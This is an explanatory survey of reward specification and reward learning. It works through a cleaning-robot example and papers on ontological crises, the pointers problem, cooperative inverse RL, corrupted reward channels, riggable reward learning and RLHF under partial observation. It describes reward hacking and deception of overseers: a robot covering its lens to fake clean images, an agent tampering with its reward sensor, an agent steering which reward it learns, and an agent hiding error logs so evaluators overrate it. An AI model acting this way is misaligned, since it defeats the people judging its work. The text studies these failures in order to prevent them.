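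| Prior that A is Clean | One clean-looking day | Ten in a row | Improved brush, any number of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.878 | 0.491 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.097 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.012 | 0.1 |

A designer who puts 0.878 in the program and one who puts 0.082 want the same thing and agree about how the camera works. They disagree only about what the commands probably do.

The prior changes the robot's behaviour as well as its grades. The command that is more likely to be Clean is also more likely to produce a revealing dirty-looking image, so the robot should use that command each day. If the prior probability that A is Clean is 0.9, the robot uses A for ten days while the images look clean, then tries B on the eleventh. With a prior of 0.5, it tries B on the second day, and with a prior of 0.1, it starts with B.

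A bad prior does limited harm with the original brush. If A is Cover, the robot with a prior of 0.9 wastes ten days. It then alternates between the commands until a dirty-looking image shows which one is Clean. This takes five uses of B on average.

This premise doesn't stop a designer from writing the program, because the program can include a prior. For one room and two commands, the prior is a single number. For an agent acting in the wider world, it has to cover every environment the agent might consider, which is too many to list by hand. AIXI's rule sets the weights automatically from the lengths of programs, but these lengths depend on the programming language. If the description of "A is Clean" is three bits shorter than that of "A is Cover", "A is Clean" starts with eight times the weight, and p is 8/9. In another language, no more correct than the first, that description could be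 three bits longer, and p would be 1/9.

### Environments with identical histories

With the improved brush, the robot's belief never changes from its prior. A robot with a prior of 0.9 therefore uses A every day, and if A is Cover, the room is never clean.

A different function of the history wouldn't help. Any policy produces the same histories with the same probabilities in both environments, so under any history-based reward it has the same expected return in both, and the same policies are optimal in both. But the designer wants A every day in one environment and B every day in the other. Any history-based reward is therefore incorrect in at least one of them, whether "correct" means agreeing with the designer's judgement or having the right optimal policy. The best the designer can do is choose a reward that is correct in the likelier environment.

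The obvious remedy is to let the robot observe more. If a person visited once and reported on the room, the robot would know which command to use. This works unless something could make the report the same whether or not the room is dirty. Neither of the robot's two commands could do that, but an agent with many more actions might be able to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, gives an extreme version of this worry in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He writes that it "just isn't true that we know a function on webcam input" that would guarantee a safe world outside the webcam. Any video could come from an environment where the people outside the camera's view are dead. A function that rewards the video therefore rewards that environment too, and only a function that rewards no video avoids this mistake. He calls this "a fact about the territory,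 not the map", meaning that the difficulty lies in the environment and a better learning algorithm wouldn't remove it.

No evidence can guarantee that the world is as it appears. Someone looking out of a window can't rule out painted scenery. People trust cameras because a pleasant picture rarely hides a terrible scene when nobody is trying to arrange it. Yudkowsky worries about an agent that does try, because deceiving or replacing the people who supply the reward is another way to get a high score.

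Years of testing might not reveal the problem with the image-based reward. The reward is correct as long as the cleaning robot only cleans or idles, and the errors start when the robot learns to cover the lens.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner agrees that it would be extremely hard to find an objective that a smart agent could safely optimize directly, but he thinks training doesn't require one.

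Yudkowsky complains more generally that no one knows how to use rewards and sensory inputs to aim a system's goal at particular things in the environment. He argues that training can at best aim it at fairly shallow functions of the data the system receives. He grants that a goal can be about the environment, since people's own goals ended up being partly about the world around them.

### Goals that outlive their model

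A state-based reward avoids the problem with the two commands. The same function, "1 if the room is clean, 0 if not", matches what the designer wants in both environments. The robot may still not know enough about its environment to choose the right command, but its goal is correct. To write this function as a program, however, the designer has to specify which part of the robot's model represents the room and which states of that part count as clean.

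de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examines what happens when the model changes after the designer has done this. An ontology is the set of objects and properties in which a model describes the world. If the designer defines a goal in one ontology and the agent replaces it with a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. He calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent trained in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and the model may not mention them at all.

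One way to keep a goal well defined when the agent's ontology changes is to define it on the agent's percepts, as AIXI does, because the set of possible percepts stays the same. De Blanc rejects this because the agent may try to manipulate its reward signal. Another option is never to let the agent change its ontology, but he thinks such an agent would not be very powerful. He would instead translate the goal into the new ontology automatically.

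His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. It looks for two maps between the models. The first, φ, turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the second, ψ, goes the other way. Good maps should allow each model to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for example, one could translate the state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimize

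Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(O₁ ‖ O₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(O₀ ‖ O₁ψ)

Tˣ holds the transition probabilities for action x, and O holds the observation probabilities. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the version here follows the paper's text. The new utility of a state is then the expected old utility of the states that φ assigns to it.

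His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the rightmost cell and 0 to the others, which is what most people would expect.

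De Blanc calls his method for translating a goal from one model to another ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. If it worked in general, designers could write a goal for one model they understood and have a program translate it to every other model before switching the agent on.

The method also ignores the names of the states and compares only the structure of the two models. A translation that uses only actions, transitions and observations can't tell apart two states that differ in none of these. Suppose the old model of the robot with the improved brush says that A leads to a clean room, which earns 1, and B to a dirty room with a covered lens, which earns 0. The designer then finds out that the commands are the other way round and corrects the model. In both models, A leads to one clean-looking state and B to another, so the method matches the states that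 follow A with each other, and the robot now earns 1 for covering its lens.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still lists ontological crises among the major open problems for agents that are part of the world they model.

### What the designer's own words refer to

The difficulty may begin before the agent learns anything, because the designer's wishes also depend on a model. The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this case in a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things such as trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call these latent variables, quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. The pointers problem is to find which things in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define "correspond".

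Two facts about human values are hard to reconcile. People care about the actual state of the world, not only how it looks to them. But the input to their values can't be a complete physical description of the world, because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The input seems to consist of high-level objects, and some of these may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as satisfying that value.

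A more practical case might be a householder in 1850 who wants a room free of miasma, the bad air that many doctors then blamed for disease. Nothing in a modern model of the world corresponds to miasma. A robot could remove smells, damp or bacteria, but each would require different actions. There may be no answer to which of these the householder "really" meant, although most of us would guess that the householder wanted to stay healthy.

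An agent trying to help a person may therefore make bad predictions if it uses the person's model. If it uses a better model, the variables that the person's values depend on may be undefined. A designer can improve the agent's model but not the person's.

*The Pointers Problem* doesn't claim that every concept is as problematic as "ghost". "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. Even a very different mind would have reason to notice this pattern, because it helps with prediction.

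*Natural Latents* (2025) develops this idea into conditions that guarantee a latent variable in one model will translate into another. Roughly, the variable must explain all the connections between several parts of the world, and it must be possible to infer it without relying on any single part. Suppose the robot's brush always leaves the whole floor clean or the whole floor dirty. Either half then shows whether the other is clean, so "the floor is clean" meets both conditions. Any good model of the two halves should contain something equivalent, so a designer could expect this goal to survive a change of model.

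But "the image looks clean" meets the same conditions for the two halves of the camera image, so it would translate just as well. The designer still has to specify which parts of the world the variable should explain. *Natural Latents* acknowledges that agents who want to communicate have to work out which words refer to which parts, and it presents its conditions as a first step.

### When the reward function stops applying

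If a reward function refers to things that may not exist, it may be unclear what it would mean for the function to be correct. Alignment researchers usually discuss this question as outer alignment. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, calls a training objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if the best policy for the goal that its behaviour reveals takes no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. This definition is close to the sense of "correct" that concerns optimal policies.

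A footnote explains perfect training in reinforcement learning as acting on the optimal policy for "the actual MDP that it experiences". In the comments on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked whether this meant only the environment during training or also the one after deployment, and which MDP was the actual one, given that the world keeps changing. Hubinger replied that he meant both environments. He didn't think change was a serious problem, since one can treat it as part of a more abstract state. But he conceded that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that at this point outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept".

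A reward program returns a number for every input, so it is easy to miss gaps in the designer's judgement. Suppose the cleaning robot's program counts dirty patches on the floor and returns 1 when it finds none. If builders take the floor up, the program returns 1, but the designer never considered whether a room without a floor is clean, so there is no judgement to compare this number with. This would matter little if such cases were rare accidents, but a robot that could take up floors itself might do so in every room. Nobody could then say whether the function's optimal policy was the one the designer wanted until the designer had decided how to judge rooms without floors.

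### Tasks with a known reward program

The argument that a correct reward function can be written down in advance is strongest for tasks where people have already written one. In chess, the reward function gives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and no new fact about the world will show that these rewards are wrong.

In chess, the right reward doesn't depend on the environment, because the list of moves fixes the final position and the rules determine who has won. An agent's uncertainty about its opponent affects which moves it should choose, but not the reward for a finished game. If two opponents produce identical games, both games deserve the same reward, even if the agent can't tell the opponents apart. The designer also doesn't need the agent's model to specify the reward, because the rules define what a king and a square are.

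A correct reward function for proving a formal statement can be written in advance, because a proof checker needs only the text of the statement and the proof. It tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by permitted rules. If the person who wrote the statement left out a condition, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, which is a mild form of the pointers problem.

In a video game, the right reward may well depend on something that the screen doesn't show. The screen might look the same whether or not there is treasure behind a wall. But the premise that the model doesn't exist yet is false here, because the programmers defined the treasure as a variable before any agent played, and the reward program can read it from the game's memory. The same is true of a simulated cleaning robot, since the simulation stores the condition of the room as a variable.

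The real robot with two unknown commands and its original brush is an intermediate case. The right reward depends on which command is Clean, but the two possible environments produce different histories in the long run. If the robot keeps trying both commands, a program with any reasonable prior will therefore eventually give almost exactly the right rewards.

Some tasks are closed only by convention. Traditional rule sets for the board game Go mostly agree about who has won but differ in a few rare positions. Engineers who build Go programs use a rule set called Tromp–Taylor, which gives every finished game a score that a computer can calculate. AlphaGo's designers trained it under these rules. Nobody had shown that they were the true rules of Go, but a game doesn't require that.

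Demski and Garrabrant describe a video game as a function from a sequence of button presses to a sequence of pixels, with the player outside it. An agent in the real world is part of its environment, so it may be able to change things that its designer assumed were fixed. If a chess program could edit the file that stores the board, its list of moves would no longer determine the position, and the right reward would depend on what had happened to the file. An answer to the forum question *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?* treats the ways an agent can hack a loss function as part of the function's specification. By that standard, a chess reward that reads an editable file isn't outer aligned, even if it applies the rules of chess perfectly. Calling the chess program correct assumes that the agent can act only by making legal moves.

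Designers can make other tasks more like chess. They can bolt the lens cover shut, add a dust sensor that the robot can't reach, or use the robot only in rooms they have studied. They also don't need a function that works in every environment, since one that works in all the likely ones has a high expected value. These points are convincing for a robot with a brush and three actions, but much less so for an agent that is meant to act in places its designers haven't studied and in ways they haven't thought of. The argument against writing a reward in advance is strongest for that kind of agent.

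### The best reward for a given agent

A different approach makes the question easier by asking for less. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward that drives an agent's learning from the score by which its designer judges the result. The designer's score F grades whole histories. The best reward function is whichever one leads this particular agent to the highest expected score in a given range of environments:

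r* = arg max(r ∈ R) Σ(M) Pr(M) · E[F(h) | agent G learns from r in environment M]

If the set of candidate reward functions is finite, at least one of them is best. A designer can find it by simulating every candidate in the environments and comparing the histories that result. If several tie for best, any of them will do.

The answer depends on the agent, sometimes in surprising ways. Suppose that the cleaning robot has its original brush and the two unknown commands, with even odds on which is Clean. It remembers nothing before yesterday. It repeats a command that earned 1 and changes command after earning 0. If the designer may reward each kind of image with either 1 or 0, there are four candidates:

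| Reward for "looks clean" | Reward for "looks dirty" | What the robot does | Expected clean days in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | changes command after a dirty-looking image | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | changes command after a clean-looking image | 4.4 |
| 1 | 1 | never changes command | 4.0 |
| 0 | 0 | changes command every day | 4.0 |

The best function rewards the robot for dirty-looking images. Only the Clean command can produce such an image, so the reward makes this simple robot repeat the right command. But the function doesn't express the designer's judgement, and under this reward a robot that could plan ahead and was allowed to idle would idle every day.

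Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, report a similar effect in a partially observable environment. A simulated bird looks for a worm in three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The designer scores the bird by the number of worms it eats. The bird observes its position and whether it is hungry, but it sees the worm only when both are on the same square. It plans far ahead but treats each observation as if it were the full state, so it can't keep track of which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

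The candidate rewards were weighted sums of two terms. One was 1 when the bird had just eaten. The other was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, so it favoured actions the bird had neglected. A search over the weights chose 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for neglected actions. The average results over 200 trials of 200,000 steps were:

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
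|---|---|---|
| Rewarded with the designer's own score | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Rewarded with the best weighted sum | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Planner that tracks its belief about the worm | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

Rewarding this bird with the designer's own score worked far worse than giving it no reward at all. With the best weighted sum as its reward, the bird was about 65% as successful as an agent with a proper belief, although it still did not know where the worm was.

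Sorg and colleagues also tested whether a good reward carries over to a new environment. In one grid, the agent couldn't tell two squares in a dark room apart. In another, a fan blew it off course. Using the weights that were best in the first grid, the agent earned 0.0782 worms per step in the second. It earned 0.0806 with weights found by searching in the second grid, and only 0.0335 with the designer's own score as its reward.

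Other cases depend more on the exact reward values. Singh and colleagues simulated an agent that scores only for not being hungry but can't eat while it is thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalized thirst while hungry, but only a narrow range of penalties worked, and 0.04 worked best. Rewards that made drinking too attractive left the agent too little time to eat.

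These experiments show that a search can find useful rewards for limited agents. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the advantage disappears for an agent with no limits, because such an agent can do no better than pursue the designer's own score. They saw this in a version of the worm task where the bird could see everything. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no other reward beat the designer's score. A designer of very capable agents would therefore gain little from this search and would still have to write F.

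The framework takes F and the probabilities of the environments as given. In the simulations, the experimenters knew both because they built the worlds and could count every worm. With the improved brush, F is the number of days on which the room was actually clean, and the robot's record doesn't contain that number. Singh and colleagues model their approach on evolution, where nobody has to write F down because animals either leave descendants or don't. A designer has no such automatic score and must write one or try to learn it from people.

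## Can human feedback reveal the correct reward function?

People show what they want through their actions, their approval and their choices between results, so a system might learn a reward function that nobody can write down. Inverse reinforcement learning infers one from people's actions, which it assumes are close to optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that someone who acts optimally can be a poor teacher. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't stop to show a watching robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

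### Reward as evidence

Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ determines the reward function, and only the human knows θ. At each step, both players see the state of the world, s, choose their actions and see what the other chose. Both get the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the robot has to work out θ from what the human does.

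In this game, a reward signal that a person sends is just another human action. Suppose the cleaning robot thinks its designer is equally likely to want clean rooms or clean-looking images. The designer visits every evening and presses an approval button with probability 0.9 if satisfied and 0.1 if not. One day the robot covers the lens, and the designer doesn't press the button. The probability that the designer wants clean rooms is now

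(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Unlike AIXI, this robot would gain nothing by pressing the button itself, because its presses don't change θ or provide any information about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every such game has an equivalent single-agent POMDP. Each hidden state in this POMDP pairs a world state with a value of θ, so the unknown reward function is part of the hidden state. The robot can act optimally by tracking only the current world state and its belief about θ.

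The game also gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, the robot can infer that the two items are worth about the same and make 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of the human's items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

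Solving these games takes a lot of computation because each action in the equivalent POMDP must specify a human action for every possible θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the human has full information to remove this exponential factor without losing optimality. Their method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems it let them solve, the human acted to teach the robot, and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching.

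Even a handwritten reward function can serve as evidence about the true reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes inverse reward design, a method that infers the true reward from the function the designer wrote and the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose the designer rewarded clean-looking images, having in mind an environment with no picture for the robot to hang over its lens. The robot could infer that the designer might have meant either clean images or clean rooms, so it would have a reason to be careful with Cover.

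These methods still require the designer to supply the possible values of θ, a prior over them, and a correct account of how the human's actions depend on θ. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that both the human and the robot see the state of the world. A robot with two commands whose effects it doesn't know could learn for certain that its designer wants clean rooms and still not know which command cleans them.

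### A corrupted reward channel

The evidence may be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. In another example, a cooperative agent misreads a supervisor's action in one state as a wish to stay there.

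Their model adds a corruption function to an ordinary MDP:

- Ṙ(s) is the true reward for state s, a number from 0 to 1.
- C(s, r) is the reward the agent observes in state s when the true reward is r.
- R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)) is therefore the observed reward for state s.

The agent sees the state and the observed reward, while the designer judges the agent by the true reward. For example, a cleaning robot might get an observed reward of 1 for each image that looks clean. The two rewards agree after the actions Clean and Idle, but after Cover the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

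Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this model. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment, with true reward Ṙ(s), with another whose true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and whose corruption function produces the same observed rewards.

In the cleaning robot's mirror environment, the designer wants dirty rooms. The robot receives the same images and numbers as before, so it can't tell the two environments apart. If it cleans on n of ten days, its expected true return and regret are:

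| Environment | True return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer wants clean rooms | 0.8n | 8 | 8 − 0.8n |
| Designer wants dirty rooms | 10 − 0.8n | 10 | 0.8n |

The two regrets always add up to 8, so at least one is 4 or more. The robot can do no better than clean on half the days.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the agent can learn nothing from the observed reward if it could have any relation to the true one. They therefore assume that the designers know that some states are safe, meaning that the observed reward there is correct, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there. Even then, agents that use Bayes' rule to allow for possible corruption can have nearly the maximum regret.

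The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the shower breaks the sensor, no reading taken elsewhere contradicts the one in the shower. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn in one state about the reward for another. For example, while the lens is uncovered, the designer could tell the robot what a day of Cover is worth. A single report from a safe state can then correct an error. Without a safe state, 2q + 1 reports on the same state from different places are enough, because at most q of them can be wrong.

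"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" identifies two of the methods it compares as the safest. In one, the agent learns values from stories. In the other, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent gets reliable evaluations of only some situations. Both can provide information about states the agent isn't in, but the designer has to know either a safe state or a limit on the number of corrupt ones. Taking a majority of reports wouldn't help if they all came through the same covered camera.

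Quantilization, which makes the agent's choices partly random, can also help if states with a high true reward greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### Feedback the agent can steer

In that model, the true reward function is fixed and only the signal can mislead. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent whose actions can also affect which reward function it ends up treating as correct. The agent learns its reward function and optimises for it at the same time. Its learning process takes a complete history h and returns a probability ρ(R | h) for each candidate reward function R. The agent tries to maximise

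Σₕ Pr(h) Σ_R ρ(R | h) R(h)

An action can increase this sum by producing a history that scores well under a given reward function, or by making an easier reward function more probable.

For example, suppose the cleaning robot has to ask one of two residents what they want and then do it for ten days, earning 1 point for each day that goes as that resident wishes. The robot already knows that Ana wants a clean room and Ben wants it to keep still. It can expect 8 points if it asks Ana, but it can get 10 by asking Ben and then idling. The robot therefore asks Ben, although it learns nothing new from his answer.

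A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected final probability of some reward function. Here, the robot can make the probability of Ben's reward function either 0 or 1. It would ask Ben even if doing so lost it a point under both reward functions, because it would still score 9 rather than 8. But asking Ana and then idling would score one point more than asking Ben under either resident's reward function. Armstrong and colleagues list such strictly dominated decisions among the pitfalls, along with agents that refuse to learn.

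The designer could prevent rigging by giving each resident an equal chance of being the one whose wishes count, but the robot may still have a reason to choose its goal to suit the circumstances. Suppose the power is off on half of all days, which makes cleaning impossible, and the robot has to choose one of two rules before it knows whether the power is on. It can serve Ana on days with power and Ben on days without, or the reverse. Both rules give each resident's reward function a probability of 0.5, so the process is unriggable. Yet the robot earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 a day under the first rule and only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 under the second.

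An uninfluenceable process rules this out by making the correct reward function depend on facts about the environment μ that the agent can discover but not choose:

ρ(R | h) = Σ_μ Pr(R | μ) Pr(μ | h)

For instance, the robot might have to serve whoever signed the lease before the robot arrived. It can check the lease, but its actions can't change who signed. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent that uses Bayes' rule can't expect to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction.

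The designer has to provide Pr(R | μ), which specifies which reward function is correct given the facts. In the example, the robot can find out who signed the lease, but the designer has to decide that the lease settles the question. The answer also depends on the prior over environments, as before.

### An evaluator who sees only part of the behaviour

Many language models learn from a simpler kind of feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs or recorded runs, an algorithm fits a reward model to their choices, and a policy learns to score well on that model. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when the people comparing see only part of what the agent did.

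They start with an evaluator who sees everything. Let G(s) be the return of a run s, where a run is a sequence of states. The evaluator prefers run s to run s′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(s) − G(s′))))

A higher β means a more consistent evaluator. If β is 1, the evaluator prefers a run that is better by one point 73% of the time, and one that is better by three points 95% of the time. With enough comparisons, we can therefore infer the difference in return between any two runs from these frequencies. This determines G up to an added constant, which doesn't change which policy is best.

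Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees only a record o of the run and holds a belief B(s | o), the probability of each run s given that record. The evaluator compares records by their expected returns, Σₛ B(s | o) G(s). If each run can produce only one record, and the algorithm assumes that the evaluator sees everything, it learns the return that each run appears to have, and the policy learns to maximise this apparent return.

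In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, or add an instruction that discards error messages. The returns are:

- 11 if it installs both
- 1 if it stops after the drivers
- −4 if CUDA fails and the log shows the error
- −5 if CUDA fails and the agent hides the error

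A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after the drivers. If the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that such a log conceals a failure, it appears to be worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors therefore has an apparent return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Its true return is only 3. The table also shows what happens if CUDA succeeds 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that an ambiguous log conceals a failure:

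| Agent's choice after the drivers | True return, 50% success | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% success | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |

When installing CUDA succeeds half the time, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, although it should log them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent has a higher apparent return than the best policy and makes the evaluator overestimate its return by more on average. A more suspicious evaluator would solve the problem in this example, because logging errors would appear better to an evaluator who thought the chance of a concealed failure was above 5/6.

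When installing CUDA rarely succeeds, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping looks suspicious, so it tries to install CUDA anyway and logs the likely failure to show that it has nothing to hide. This is overjustification, in which the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimate of its return but earns a lower true return. Another example from Lang and colleagues is a PhD student who spends the weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. In the CUDA case, no level of suspicion from the evaluator leads to the right policy, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while hiding errors sometimes produces a visible success.

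They prove that at least one of these two failures occurs whenever each run produces a definite record and RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over an optimal one that it rates lower. The selected policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the optimal one, so the gap between its apparent and true return is larger. This gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected policy must therefore have a higher average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average underestimate, which is overjustification, or both.

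For the cleaning robot, suppose the designer compares days by their camera images alone and thinks that a clean-looking image comes from a covered lens with probability c. A clean-looking image then appears to be worth 1 − c, so the apparent returns are 1 − c for Cover, 0.8(1 − c) for Clean and 0 for Idle. Cover appears best unless c is 1, in which case all three tie. A more suspicious designer does no better, because raising c lowers the apparent returns of Cover and Clean in the same proportion.

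An evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic. The evaluator could calculate the policy's value without looking at any records.

### When feedback determines the return

An algorithm that knew the evaluator's beliefs might do better, because it could credit feedback to what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues work out how much this would reveal. Suppose the algorithm knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. It can then narrow the possible return functions to those of the form

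G + G′ + constant

where G′ satisfies two conditions:

- Its average under the evaluator's belief is zero for every record.
- It is the return function of some reward function on single states.

Adding such a G′ changes the value of individual runs but not how valuable any record appears to the evaluator, so the evaluator would make the same choices. Feedback determines the return function, up to a constant, only if zero is the only G′ that meets both conditions.

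Suppose c is 0.5 for the cleaning robot. A clean room is worth 1, and a dirty room is worth 0 whether or not a picture covers the lens. A clean-looking image therefore appears to be worth 0.5. It would also appear to be worth 0.5 if a clean room were worth 0 and a dirty room with a covered lens were worth 1. The designer would give the same feedback in both cases, so the algorithm could reward Cover even with a perfect model of the designer's beliefs.

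The ambiguity disappears if the designer also specifies that the reward depends only on the condition of the room. All dirty rooms must then have the same reward, so the difference in apparent value between the two images is half the difference in reward between a clean room and a dirty one. The feedback shows that the apparent values differ by 0.5, so a clean room is worth 1 point more than a dirty one. The designer has to supply this restriction because no comparison of images could reveal it.

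The assumed beliefs needn't be exact. If the algorithm assumed that c was 0.2, it would estimate that a clean room is worth 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 points more than a dirty one, which still makes Clean the best action. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return function.

They tested the approach on two installation tasks with a simulated evaluator. In the second task, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, another package. By default, the log shows only errors, so it looks the same whether NumPy installed successfully or the agent never tried. The agent can also request a long log that shows success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. The researchers fitted one reward model in the usual way and another that took the evaluator's beliefs into account, then computed the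 best policy for each:

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about an ambiguous log | Ordinary RLHF | With known beliefs | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | hide errors | hide errors | log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | install and log errors | stop | stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% installed | stop | install with default log | install with default log |
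| NumPy, 50% | 10% installed | install with long log | install with default log | install with default log |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, while the version with known beliefs succeeded in three. The feedback is still ambiguous for CUDA because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, returns of 31 with suppression and −9 without would lead to the same feedback as returns of 11 for each. Lang and colleagues attribute their success in one of the two CUDA cases to luck, since the theory predicts the same ambiguity in both. For NumPy, the feedback determines the return function.

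These tests support the theory, but they were very small. Each model learned from 28 pairs of runs, and the method used the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. In a real application, someone would have to find out what each evaluator believes about every possible record. An algorithm could also choose badly among the remaining return functions. In one of the paper's examples, some of these functions lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF.

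### Beliefs about features

A real evaluator who watches a robot is likely to think that it cleaned the floor or broke a vase, but doesn't assign a probability to every possible sequence of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, the high-level properties that matter to the evaluator.

Each run s has a list of feature strengths λ(s), and the evaluator has a list of weights w, one for each feature. The true return is λ(s) · w, the sum of the strengths after each is multiplied by its weight. The evaluator sees a record o of the run, believes the feature strengths are ε(o), and gives feedback based on ε(o) · w. These beliefs can be wrong even if the record is complete. For example, an evaluator may read every line of an attempted mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it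 is correct.

In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An algorithm that accounted for this mistake could treat the positive feedback as evidence that grasping the ball is good, rather than that holding the hand in front of it is good.

An algorithm that knows λ and ε can determine the true returns from feedback if the evaluator's beliefs about the records are varied enough. This means that every list of feature strengths that can occur is a weighted sum of the lists ε(o). Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete.

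Suppose the cleaning robot's designer puts some weight on the number of clean evenings and possibly some on the number of days with a covered lens. After seeing ten clean-looking images, the designer believes there were five of each. After ten dirty-looking images, the designer believes there were none of either. Feedback on these records can reveal only the sum of the two weights. If the designer also sees a photograph from another camera and concludes that there was one day with a covered lens and no clean evenings, feedback on that record reveals the second weight, and subtracting it from the sum gives the first. This works even if the designer is wrong about the clean-looking images, as long as the algorithm correctly models what the designer believes.

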